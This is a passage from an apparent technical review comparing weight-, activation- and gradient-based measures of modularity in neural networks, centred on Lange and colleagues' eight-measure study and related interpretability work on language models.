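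The comparison also understates how much the two kinds of graph can differ. Aswani and Sethi calculated correlations only for pairs of units already connected by a weight, so their graph leaves out ties like the one between h1 and h2. Hod and colleagues included such ties, which made their graph much denser.

### Communities in language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia articles. Their units are the individual numbers in the residual stream, 4,096 of them in Llama and OLMo, recorded at the last token of each passage. They connected each unit to the 20 others with which it correlated most strongly, kept the signs of the correlations, and searched for communities before and after each layer's attention step.

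Fernando and Guitchounts found between 6 and 87 communities at each point in every model. They also found communities in OLMo before training, when its weights were still random. They calculated how a small change in each unit would affect the units one layer later. In all 32 layers of the untrained model, the communities captured this pattern better than random groups of the same sizes, and by a larger margin than in any of the trained models. Communities can therefore reflect how signals move through a network without being a product of learning, and they recommend comparing every activation graph with one from an untrained network.

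Training did change the role of units that link several communities. In 24 of the fully trained OLMo's 32 layers, small changes to these units had significantly larger effects than changes to units tied mainly to one community. Before training, this was true in none of the layers. In Gemma, changes to the linking units had significantly smaller effects in 13 of 42 layers and larger effects in only 4. All the passages came from one dataset. Fernando and Guitchounts doubt that other text would change their findings, but they did not test this.

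Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, asked whether the units that matter most for predicting rare words form modules. Liu correlated the units' activations over 1,000 contexts in the final layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M, and compared their Q with that of random groups of the same size. In GPT-2 XL, Q was 0.11 for units with positive effects, 0.07 for units with negative effects and 0.09 for random groups. The Pythia results were similar, and none of the differences were significant.

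The result is weaker than Liu's conclusion that these units are spread out and do not form clusters. Each graph seems to contain only the units in the group, so Q measures whether the group splits into smaller communities. A group that formed one tight module would also score close to zero. A test for such a module would need to include the surrounding units in the graph.

Co-activation also doesn't show that the model uses the units as a group. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts methods from brain imaging to find networks of co-active units, and reports that disabling certain networks with less than 2% of the units severely impaired the models. This shows that those units are important, but not that they work separately from the rest.

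Shilov and colleagues ran a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B. For each of a million prompts, they selected the five highest-ranked units in each layer, then grouped units that were selected together unusually often. They counted a group as explaining a prediction if removing the group substantially changed the prediction and removing almost all the other units in the same layers preserved it. When they ranked units by activation alone, the groups explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of test prompts. Ranking units by activation times gradient (the prediction's sensitivity to that unit) raised this to 9.9%.

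Shuffled groups explained 2.9%, slightly more than the activation-based ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the activation-based groups, because Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups from units that the gradient method had already selected. Their test also used only the most active units on each prompt, not correlations across all activations. Still, units that were strongly active together seldom accounted for a prediction together. Gradients without activations explained 6.3%, so the activations added useful information.

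## What do gradients reveal, and which gradients?

Gradients measure how a network reacts to small changes while it processes real inputs. They therefore help show whether the network uses a connection, which weights alone do not show, and whether one unit affects another, which correlations do not show. They also take little compute. Cutting connections one at a time to measure how much each one matters for the loss would take almost 17 million runs per input for two layers of 4,096 units. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on measuring interactions between units, points out that the compute a gradient method needs grows with the number of units, not the number of pairs.

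However, "gradient-based" can refer to several different quantities, and they can disagree about the same two units.

### Responding alike and acting alike

Lange and colleagues distinguish upstream similarity, which is likeness in how two units respond to inputs, from downstream similarity, which is likeness in how they affect outputs. Correlation is an upstream measure. Their gradient-based upstream measure is input sensitivity. For each input in the dataset, they calculate the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input number. The table of these derivatives is a Jacobian, with one row per hidden unit. To compare two units, they take the dot product of their rows, which means multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding up the products:

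input sensitivity(i, j) = | Σ (∂hᵢ/∂x) · (∂hⱼ/∂x) | / K, summed over all K inputs.

In the two-track network, the rows for h1 and h2 are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and their dot product is 1. Dividing by 1.25, the dot product of each row with itself, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.8. This equals the correlation between h1 and h2 when the inputs are independent and equally variable. For linear units, input sensitivity is the covariance they would have on such inputs, whatever the real dataset looks like.

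Input sensitivity therefore avoids the false link between ducks and shadows. When the cross-track weights are zero, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their dot product is 0 however strongly the two counts correlate. But input sensitivity also counts changes that never occur in the data, such as a duck losing its shadow.

Output sensitivity uses the Jacobian from hidden units to outputs, in which each hidden unit has a column:

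output sensitivity(i, j) = | Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) | / K, summed over all K inputs.

For h1 and h2, this is also 0.8 after normalization, but only because both layers of the example have the same weights. If the cross-track weights were zero in the second layer only, input sensitivity would stay at 0.8 and output sensitivity would fall to 0, because the two units would respond to similar inputs but affect different outputs.

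Two units can have an output sensitivity of 0 even when they affect the same outputs. If h1 raises y1 and y2 equally, and h2 raises y1 as much as it lowers y2, the products of their effects on each output cancel.

### Lipson's argument for second derivatives

Another downstream measure comes from engineering. Lipson, in *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, defines functional modularity as the localization of function in parts of a structure. He proposes choosing a part and measuring how much the system's function depends on the part's elements. The part is less modular the more this dependence varies with elements outside it. A carburetor is a module in this sense because engineers can replace it with a newer one without affecting the rest of the engine.

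The derivative of a system's performance with respect to one element measures how much performance depends on that element. Differentiating again with respect to a second element measures how much that dependence changes with the second element. Suppose performance is 3a + 2b. The effect of a is 3 whatever the value of b, so the second derivative with respect to a and b is 0, and the two elements can belong to separate modules. If performance is instead a × b, the effect of a is equal to b, so the second derivative is 1 and neither element has a function independent of the other.

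Lipson takes second derivatives with respect to pairs of parameters, which in a neural network would be weights and biases. Lange and colleagues adapt the idea to pairs of activations and use the loss L as the measure of performance:

Hessian similarity(i, j) = | Σ ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ | / K, summed over all K inputs.

The Hessian is the table of all these second derivatives. A large entry is a reason to put two units in the same module.

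In a ReLU network, Hessian similarity is closer to output sensitivity than Lipson's argument suggests. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the outputs change at constant rates, so their second derivatives are zero and all the curvature comes from the loss. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the two measures are identical.

Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss instead, which first converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and this can reverse the result. Suppose y1 and y2 are the scores for two classes in the two-track network with no cross-track weights. With squared errors, the Hessian similarity of h1 and h2 is 0. With cross-entropy it is 1 after normalization, the highest possible value, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between y1 and y2, and h1 and h2 push this difference in opposite directions. By Lipson's criterion h1 and h2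 really are linked, since the effect of h1 on the loss depends on h2, but the link comes entirely from the loss because nothing passes between the tracks.

### Likeness and influence

None of these measures shows whether one unit drives another. That takes an interaction edge, built from the derivative of one unit with respect to another. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use integrated gradients to connect a unit j in one layer to a unit i in the next:

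edge(j → i) = hⱼ × ∫₀¹ (∂hᵢ/∂hⱼ) dα, with the derivative taken after multiplying all activations in j's layer by α.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations move in a straight line from a baseline of zero to their actual values. The integral is the average derivative along this path. Researchers first used the method to explain outputs in terms of inputs, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended it to hidden units.

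Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the edges entering a unit add up to its activation. With x1 = x2 = 1, the edges into h1 are 1 and 0.5, and h1 is 1.5. In a ReLU layer without biases, the derivative is constant along the path, so each edge into an active unit is the weight times the input activation.

Neither similarity nor interaction between units implies the other. h1 and h2 have a similarity of 0.8, but changing one has no effect on the other because they are in the same layer. In the earlier example of c = a − b, changing b changes c, but the two are uncorrelated. Clustering by similarity may group near-copies that do the same job, while clustering by interaction may group a sequence of units that each do something different.

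In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of edge to explain image classifiers. They group units that respond to similar image patches, then connect groups in adjacent layers with integrated gradients. They report that a large integrated gradient between two units is a good sign that removing the first would change which patches most strongly activate the second. They build a separate graph for each class of image, so the method does not produce a single partition of the network.

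Interaction edges connect pairs, so they are poorly suited to the joint effects that interested Lipson. If c = a × b and both a and b are 1, integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each, just as they would if c were the average of a and b. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that integrated gradients divide every joint effect among the individual variables involved.

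### A large weight with no gradient

Gradients can reveal the inactive unit that made the weight-based measure misleading, h2 with a bias of −2. For inputs between 0 and 1, the sum entering h2 is at most −0.5, so a slight change in x2 leaves h2 at zero. The derivative of h2 with respect to x2 is therefore 0 on all the data, although the weight between them is as large as any in the network.

Plain gradients keep the connections leaving h2. Since y2 = 0.5 h1 + h2, the derivative of y2 with respect to h2 is 1, even though no input in this range changes h2. Integrated gradients remove these connections too, because they multiply the derivative by h2's activation, which is 0. The table shows Q for the two tracks, assuming that both inputs vary over the same range and that the integrated gradients are root-mean-square averages over the data.

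| Edge | Edges into h2 | Edges out of h2 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.167 |
| Derivative | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.142 |
| Integrated gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.056 |

Only the integrated gradients give the same score as deleting h2. The similarity measures also disagree. With input sensitivity, h2 has a row of zeros and so counts as unused, but with output sensitivity it still has a similarity of 0.8 to h1, so a unit that does nothing looks like a normal member of a cluster.

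### Small changes and large ones

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and larger changes can have different effects. Suppose a unit computes c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are each 0 or 1. Then c is 0.5 if both are 1, and otherwise 0. If a = 1 and b = 0, the derivative of c with respect to b is 0, although changing b to 1 would raise c to 0.5. The second derivative with respect to a and b is 0 on all four inputs. Yet a affects c only when b is 1, which is the kind of dependence Lipson wanted to detect.

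Saturated units cause a similar problem. A sigmoid unit that receives an input of 5 outputs 0.993, and its derivative is only 0.0066. Multiplying the derivative by the incoming activation of 5 gives an edge score of 0.033, but setting that activation to zero would lower the output by 0.493. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) warns that such scores can cause researchers to miss important intermediate units when they trace how a language model produces an answer.

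Integrated gradients give the correct 0.493 here because the path includes the steep part of the sigmoid. However, in *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, for one connection in a language model, the gradient was close to zero along the first and last fifth of the path. The output barely changes in these stretches, so the small gradient is not itself an error. But they used only five steps to approximate the integral, so few steps fell where the gradient was informative. They propose a path that follows the model's gradients instead of a straight line. On six tasks, this improved how faithfully the selected connections reproduced the full model's behaviour by up to 17.7%.

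This makes the path another choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) lists several alternatives to the straight line, including paths that stay close to the training data. Apollo Research argues that the straight line is the only path that satisfies five plausible requirements, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows that it is unique under four different sets of axioms. Both results depend on accepting the axioms, and one commenter on Apollo Research's post rejected completeness, one of the five.

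Even with a straight path, researchers have to choose where it starts. Apollo Research considers zero and the average activation, and says it has no principled way to choose between them. The edges also depend on how biases are treated. In the example of c = ReLU(a + b − 1.5), take a = b = 1. If the bias stays fixed at −1.5, c is active only over the last quarter of the path from zero, so a and b each get an edge of 0.25. Bushnaq and colleagues instead treat the bias as the activation of an extra unit, which also starts at zero. Then c is active along the whole path, so a and b each get an edge of 1 and the bias gets −1.5. Both versions satisfy completeness, but the edges from a and b differ by a factor of four.

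### Opposite signs that cancel

To score a whole network, researchers have to combine gradients from many inputs. Lange and colleagues add them up before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose one unit outputs x + 3, another outputs |x|, and the dataset consists of the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2. The products of the derivatives are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the input sensitivity is 0, although both units depend only on x. The correlation between their outputs is also 0. Taking absolute values first would give an average of 1.

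To avoid cancellation, Bushnaq and colleagues square each edge's strength, average over the data and take the square root. This root mean square gives more weight to rare but strong interactions. An edge with a strength of 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01 but a root mean square of 0.1. The measure is therefore suited to finding interactions that matter on even a few inputs. However, the averaged edges no longer add up to a unit's activation, so completeness holds only for single inputs.

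### Gradients of what?

Downstream measures also depend on which quantity researchers differentiate, as we saw with the two losses for the separate tracks. A unit may matter a lot for one output and not at all for another.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which the first derivatives of KL divergence make every connection appear irrelevant. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so it can be used to score how far cutting a connection changes a model's predictions. The unaltered model has a divergence of 0 from itself, which is the lowest possible value, and every first derivative is zero at a minimum. The first derivatives of the loss are also zero on any input where the loss has reached its minimum. Second derivatives are usually nonzero at these points. In the two-track network with squared errors,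 the Hessian similarity of h1 and h2 is 0.8 however well the outputs match their targets.

The gradients used in training are derivatives of the loss with respect to weights, not activations. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) grouped units by the similarity of these gradients, on the theory that weights that change together belong to the same computation. They then measured the share of the total squared weight that lay inside clusters. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters, the share was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters and slightly less than 0.6 for clusters based on the weights themselves.

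### Attribution graphs of language models

The largest gradient-based graphs now come from language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a model with an auxiliary network trained to imitate them. This network's units, called features, are each active on few inputs and are easier to interpret than the original units. For a given prompt and output, an attribution graph connects the active features. Each edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation.

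Ameisen and colleagues calculate these derivatives while holding the model's attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed. This makes interactions linear, so no integration is needed and the edges entering a feature add up exactly to its input. But because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

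To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the edges reflect real influence, at least over short distances, but the predictions became much less accurate over many layers.

The problem with h2 also appears at this scale. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, which they call interference. They tried to remove it by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense, but some extremely small weights also ranked among the strongest because their features were so often active together. The correction brought back part of the dependence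 on co-activation that makes activation-based graphs hard to interpret.

Gradients multiplied by activations also have a blind spot, which is inactive features. One of the models has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model recognizes a name, the suppressed features do not appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. The researchers found this connection by comparing a prompt that had a familiar name with one that had an unknown name. The weights would also show it.

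Ameisen and colleagues also needed to group features to make the graphs readable. Depending on the prompt, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output, or had similar edges. They tried clustering features automatically, by what each one writes to the model and by the edges of the graph. No automatic method produced all the groupings they needed, so they grouped the features by hand.

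## Do the measures find the same modules in the same network?

Two measures can give a network the same score and still divide its units differently. Suppose the hidden layer of the two-track network has 64 units instead of two. Half of them receive only x1 and the other half only x2. Within each half, 16 units send their output only to y1 and 16 only to y2. All the weights are 1, and the inputs are positive and independent.

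Clustering the units by upstream similarity separates the 32 that receive x1 from the 32 that receive x2. Clustering them by downstream similarity separates the 32 that affect y1 from the 32 that affect y2. Both partitions have a modularity Q of 0.5, the maximum for two clusters, but they are unrelated, because knowing which input a unit receives doesn't help predict which output it affects.

A graph of the weights contains both patterns, and they score equally. Q is 0.25 whether the clusters follow the inputs, with y1 added to one cluster and y2 to the other, or the outputs, with x1 added to one and x2 to the other.

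Lange and colleagues investigated whether trained networks have this kind of double structure. They made the most direct comparison of measures so far by applying every measure to the same layers of the same networks.

### Eight measures and four predictions

Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks to classify MNIST digits. Most belonged to a main set with two hidden layers of 64 units. A second set had two layers of 256 units, and a third had five layers of 64. Within each set, the networks were regularized with different strengths of dropout, an L2 penalty, or an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. Dropout probabilities in the main set ranged from 0.05 to 0.7. They trained nine networks per setting in the main set and three in the others, and discarded any with test accuracy below 80%. They also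 analysed 100 untrained networks of each shape.

They used the four similarity measures described in the sections on activations and gradients, which they arranged in two pairs.

| | Covariance type | Sensitivity type |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Covariance of activations | Input sensitivity |
| Downstream | Hessian similarity | Output sensitivity |

Hessian similarity is in the first column because it is closely related to the covariance of the loss gradients across inputs. It still consists of derivatives, so three of the four measures are gradient-based and one is activation-based.

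Each measure has a normalized version, which divides the similarity of two units by the geometric mean of their similarities to themselves. Normalized covariance, for example, is absolute correlation. For each of the eight measures, normalized and unnormalized, Lange and colleagues searched every hidden layer separately for the partition with the highest Q.

Before the experiments, they made four predictions, all of which were wrong to some degree. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They expected L2 regularization to barely affect Q, because the penalty does not favour any particular direction in activation space, and L1 regularization to raise Q by removing connections between subnetworks. They also expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results.

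### How to compare two partitions

The main comparison uses a score called element similarity. For each unit, it counts the units shared by the two clusters that contain that unit, one from each partition, and divides by the size of the larger cluster. The average over all units is 1 if the partitions are identical.

Even unrelated partitions have an element similarity above 0, and it is higher when there are fewer clusters. In the 64-unit layer above, each upstream cluster shares 16 of its 32 units with each downstream cluster, so the element similarity is 0.5. For two unrelated partitions into six equal clusters, it would be about 0.17. Most layers in the study had between two and six clusters, so the same element similarity can reflect different amounts of agreement in different layers. Lange and colleagues tried several other ways of comparing partitions and found similar patterns.

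Comparing partitions can also exaggerate a disagreement. An anonymous reviewer of the study pointed out that Q may have many good maxima, so two very different partitions could suit the same graph. For example, a ring of six units with equally strong edges between neighbours can be cut into two halves in three ways, each giving the highest possible Q, 0.167. Any two of these partitions have an element similarity of only 0.56, hardly more than unrelated halves would have. Two runs of a search on this graph could return different partitions.

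Lange and colleagues therefore added a transfer test. They took the best partition for measure A and calculated its Q on the graph for measure B, did the reverse, and averaged the two:

transferability = [ Q(graph A, partition B) + Q(graph B, partition A) ] / 2

For two halvings of the ring, transferability is 0.167, the same as the best Q, so the test correctly shows that the difference doesn't matter. For the upstream and downstream partitions of the 64 units, transferability is −0.016, while each partition has a Q of 0.5 on its own graph, so the disagreement is real.

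Transferability is measured in units of Q and isn't adjusted for the highest Q each graph could reach. A value of 0.1 would be poor if the best Q for both graphs were 0.5, but excellent if it were 0.1.

### Upstream and downstream clusters differ

On average, measures within each family, upstream or downstream, produced similar clusters, but there was little agreement between the two families. The transfer test confirmed the pattern, so differences between equally good partitions are unlikely to explain it. The wider and deeper networks showed a similar divide.

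Whether a measure used activations or gradients mattered less. Input sensitivity consists entirely of derivatives, but its clusters resembled those from covariance more than those from output sensitivity. Within each family, covariance-type and sensitivity-type measures differed moderately, and normalization made little difference. Whether gradients and activations find different modules therefore depends on which gradients are used.

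The upstream measures agree even though their formulas don't guarantee it. Covariance gives more weight to pixel patterns that vary a lot in the dataset, whereas input sensitivity gives equal weight to a change in any pixel. The equivalence noted earlier for linear units requires independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels in a digit are far from independent.

Agreement also varied with regularization strength, which the averages obscure. At the weakest settings of all three types of regularization, Lange and colleagues found little agreement even among the upstream measures, but this agreement became very strong as regularization increased. The choice between covariance and input sensitivity may therefore matter a good deal for lightly regularized networks. At the highest L1 and L2 settings, normalization affected the downstream clusters more, and with strong L1 regularization, the unnormalized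 downstream measures agreed moderately with the upstream ones.

### What was there before training

Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks, but the agreement among upstream measures emerged only with training.

A likely reason for the first result is that the downstream measures are mathematically close in an untrained network. Such a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of roughly 0.1. With cross-entropy loss, the Hessian similarity of two units is then about a tenth of their output sensitivity, if one first subtracts each unit's average effect on the ten outputs. The two measures would therefore agree on much of the layer's structure even though the network has learned nothing, so their agreement in trained networks is weak evidence that they have found real modules.

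Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream clusters. Lange and colleagues think it plausible that the two would align better in larger networks or on more structured tasks. The small increase is consistent with that idea, but it does not show how closely the clusters would align.

### Where weights fit in

None of the eight measures was designed to be weight-based, so the study does not show whether spectral clustering of the weights would find the same modules. But some of them depend heavily on the weights in particular layers.

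In the last hidden layer, the derivative of each output with respect to a unit is the weight between them. Output sensitivity is therefore the absolute dot product of two units' outgoing weights, and it is the same for every dataset. With normalization, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. In the first hidden layer, input sensitivity is the absolute dot product of two units' incoming weights, multiplied by the share of inputs on which both units are active.

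Weight-based measures can also be upstream or downstream. Patil and colleagues group the units of a layer by their outgoing connections, using cosine distance, and then merge strongly connected clusters in adjacent layers. The first step is a downstream comparison, closely related to output sensitivity. Watanabe and colleagues instead group units that have similar incoming and outgoing connections. Lange and colleagues point out that such methods combine upstream and downstream information, which gave very different results when they analysed the two separately.

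In the layer of 64 units, a method that requires both kinds of similarity would find four clusters of 16, one for each combination of input and output. This partition describes the layer well, but it differs from those that an upstream or a downstream measure would produce. The n-cut also uses incoming and outgoing weights together, so a low n-cut does not show whether its clusters share inputs, outputs or both.

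### Do the measures agree on what increases modularity?

Researchers often care less about the exact clusters than about whether a training method makes networks more modular. Measures could agree on this even if they grouped the units differently. The table compares the trends that Lange and colleagues found in their main set of networks with the n-cuts that Filan and colleagues report for fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Brackets show the average n-cuts of shuffled copies. A higher Q or a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

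| Regularization | Q from similarity of units | n-cut before pruning | n-cut after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very weak | Starting point | 10.02 (10.17) | 8.88 (9.18) |
| Dropout | Largest rise, especially with upstream measures | 9.97 (10.30) | 8.35 (9.25) |
| L2 | Modest rise | 9.64 (9.39) | 8.34 (8.60) |
| L1 | Weak rise, similar to L2 | 9.06 (6.50) | 10.06 (2.72) |

The measures agree most clearly on dropout. It raised Q in one study and lowered the n-cut in the other, where the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout barely overlapped. Dropout also widened the gap in n-cut between the networks and their shuffled copies. After pruning, that gap was 0.90 with dropout and 0.30 without it. Both research groups had reasons to expect the opposite. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* explains that dropout encourages a unit to rely on many others in case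 some of them disappear, which might be expected to make the network harder to divide.

L2 regularization lowered the n-cut both before and after pruning. But before pruning, the regularized networks had higher n-cuts than their shuffled copies, so the reduction came from the sizes of the weights and not from their arrangement. After pruning, their n-cuts were 0.26 lower than their shuffled copies', a slightly smaller gap than without regularization. Filan and colleagues write that L2 regularization does not promote absolute clusterability after pruning, but the n-cut they report, 8.34 compared with 8.88 without it, suggests that it does. Including the runs they excluded for having n-cuts near zero would have lowered the average further.

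The measures conflict most under L1 regularization. Similarity-based Q rose a little, and the n-cut before pruning fell from 10.02 to 9.06, both of which indicate more modularity. After pruning, however, the n-cut was 10.06, the highest of any trained networks in the table, while the shuffled copies averaged only 2.72. This gap probably exaggerates how unmodular the pruned L1 networks were, because L1 regularization and pruning leave few strong weights, and shuffling these can easily create the small isolated groups described earlier. The trained networks' high n-cut is harder to explain.

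The two studies used different networks, so such conflicts may have causes other than the measures. Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and used a single strength for each penalty. Lange and colleagues did no pruning, and their main networks were much smaller. The table can show that two results conflict, but showing that the measures are responsible requires applying several of them to the same network.

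### The same measure can reverse itself

Even the n-cut alone does not rank regularizers consistently. Filan and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. Before pruning, the average n-cut was 10.69 both with and without dropout, while L2 regularization lowered it to 8.05, below the 10.25 for shuffled copies. After pruning, this apparent modularity vanished, with the L2 networks averaging 10.75 and their shuffled copies 9.76.

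On the polynomial task described earlier, L1 regularization had the opposite effect to the one it had on digits. After pruning, networks trained with it had an average n-cut of 6.67, compared with 8.01 without it, and each of the five had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. They were also much less accurate, with a test loss of 0.192 compared with 0.024, so part of the difference may be because they learned a simpler function.

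Similarity-based Q also depends on the size of the network. In the wider networks of Lange and colleagues, dropout still raised Q, but its effect was much smaller relative to those of the two penalties. L1 regularization began to raise Q, as they had predicted, at least for the downstream measures. But slightly stronger penalties stopped the networks from learning well.

In the deeper networks, dropout affected the upstream measures most in the early layers and the downstream measures most in the later layers. Two researchers using different measures could therefore agree that dropout makes a network more modular but disagree about which layers it affects most.

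Tomoda and colleagues similarly found that L2 regularization in recurrent networks raised Q when the edges were weights but not when they were correlations. Lange and colleagues did find an increase with correlations, but in feedforward networks and without any penalty on dependence between groups. Neither study shows whether L2 regularization generally makes activity more modular.

### Dropout and redundant units

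Lange and colleagues think dropout raises Q by making units redundant. If a network relies on a single unit for some information, a dropout probability of 0.5 removes that information half of the time. Two copies of the unit are both dropped only a quarter of the time, and four copies are all dropped about 6% of the time. Training with dropout may therefore turn groups of units into near-copies of one another.

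Near-copies are highly similar, so Q rises even if the groups become no more independent. The table uses the example of a layer of 64 units in four equal clusters. Its first row is the baseline, and each other row changes one of the two similarities.

| Similarity within clusters | Similarity between clusters | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.234 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.234 |

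In the second row, the units within each cluster have become more alike, but units in different clusters are as similar as before. In the third row, the clusters have become more distinct. Q is the same for both rows, although only the change in the third fits the usual idea of a module as something that works largely on its own. For the same reason, duplicating units can change a score without changing what the network computes.

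The evidence for redundancy is indirect. Dropout greatly increased Q but hardly changed the number of clusters, so Lange and colleagues concluded that the contrast between clusters had grown. As the table shows, a greater contrast could also come from lower similarity between clusters. Reporting the two averages separately would help distinguish the explanations. A more direct test would be to remove one unit from a cluster and check whether the others can replace it.

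Redundancy could explain the weaker effect in wider networks. A network with 256 units per layer may already have many spare units that carry similar information, so dropout would add less redundancy. But there could be other causes, such as the search for partitions working less well with more units.

Redundancy may also explain the lower n-cuts, as Lange and colleagues suggest, since near-copies should have similar connections and spectral clustering would tend to group them. If so, the two measures would agree on dropout because both respond to duplicated units, and neither would be evidence that the network has divided its task into parts.

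In the random-image experiments of Filan and colleagues, dropout alone was not enough to make networks more clusterable. When the networks could not learn the labels, the average n-cut after pruning was 9.31 with dropout and 9.34 without it. On the 3,000 images that networks could memorize without dropout, networks trained with dropout averaged only 21% accuracy. Six of these ten networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies, compared with all ten trained without dropout. Any copying that dropout encourages therefore seems to depend on the network having learned something useful.

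### Is MNIST a fair test?

A fair test of whether measures find the same modules would use networks known to have modules. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution. The ten digits share curves and straight lines, and the task has no obvious split into independent parts. If a layer has only weak clusters, small differences between measures could produce very different partitions.

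Low transferability could also come from a double structure like the one in the opening example, where each family of measures finds clusters that are as clear as they could be. This would be a more interesting explanation than weak clusters. The transfer test cannot fully separate the two, because transferability would be low in either case. Comparing transferability with the best Q for each measure would help, since weak clusters would also have a low best Q.

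On a task with separate parts, the measures could agree much more. If the two-track network has independent inputs, a squared-error loss and no weights between the tracks, all eight measures give h1 and h2 a similarity of zero. With several copies of each unit, they would all find the same two clusters. Patil and colleagues used logic functions with known sub-functions so they could check the clusters against a correct answer, but they did not compare upstream and downstream measures.

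A known task structure does not guarantee a modular network either. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment by Béna and Goodman on a network of two modules with an adjustable number of connections between them. The network was given images of two digits and had to decide whether they had the same parity. The survey emphasizes that sparse connections led the modules to specialize. Lange and colleagues cite the same work to caution that even extremely sparse connections do not always separate the processing. Both readings are reasonable, because sparse connections can encourage specialization without ensuring it.

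The choice of search algorithm also causes disagreement. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied the Louvain method, a fast algorithm for maximizing Q, to networks trained by reinforcement learning, and reports limitations that arise because neural networks differ from the graphs such methods were developed for. Fernando and Guitchounts used four community-detection methods on the same correlation graphs to repeat their test of units that link several communities. In the fully trained OLMo, small changes to these units had significantly larger effects in 4, 8, 12 or 24 of the 32 layers, depending on the method. In Llama, the number of layers ranged from 1 to 16. They argue that the qualitative pattern is the same for all four methods, although the layer counts differ widely.

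### Later evidence on larger and more structured networks

No study seems to have repeated the eight-measure comparison on larger networks by late 2026. Several have tested narrower versions of the question.

Measures based on weights, activations and gradients can change in the same direction when training pushes units into groups. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST with an extra loss that made hidden units respond selectively to particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. As the activations became more clustered, scores based on gradients and activations showed greater separation between the circuits for different digits, and units for the same digit became more strongly connected in the weight graph. The study did not test whether weights, activations and gradients would each give the same partition,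 and ordinary training does not include the extra loss.

Tomoda and colleagues came closer to comparing partitions. They trained recurrent networks to separate two mixed signals, with a penalty on dependence between two groups chosen in advance. They then searched the correlation graphs for the partition with the highest Q, without using those groups. The partition closely matched the groups, with a normalized mutual information of 0.93 (1 would be identical), compared with only 0.02 in networks trained without the penalty. The weight-based Q of the same groups was 0.088 with the penalty and −0.005 without it. So both correlations and weights supported the division, though the weights did so weakly. They did not search the weight graph for its own best partition.

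In the memory task, the correlation-based Q rose quickly during the first 300 training steps, while the weight-based Q rose more gradually. Comparing them partway through training would therefore have exaggerated their disagreement, at least in the runs where both eventually rose.

Research outside the modularity literature supports the distinction between upstream and downstream. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander and Alaoui (2026) looked for recurring patterns in how hidden units in image classifiers contribute to the outputs. They argue that these patterns reveal causal processes that activations alone cannot. In later layers, the contributions became sparser, and the positive and negative effects on outputs became less correlated. This is evidence that the downstream view adds information in networks larger than those trained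 on MNIST, but it doesn't show that the view produces different clusters.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) offers one explanation for why upstream and downstream measures would disagree. It reports that in vision and language models, a controlled change to the input leaves a recognizable pattern in several separate blocks of units. Later computations combine these blocks with different strengths and signs, depending on the output, so units that carry the same information can affect the output quite differently. If this is common, the two kinds of measure would disagree even with perfect data and a perfect search, because how a network stores information can differ from how it uses it.

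## Do modules found by one measure hold up when tested by another?

When two measures divide a network differently, researchers can learn more by testing both partitions on something neither measure used, such as the errors the network makes after losing a cluster. Comparing the partitions with each other does not show which is better. Researchers can also give a network separate wiring and check whether its parts then do separate jobs.

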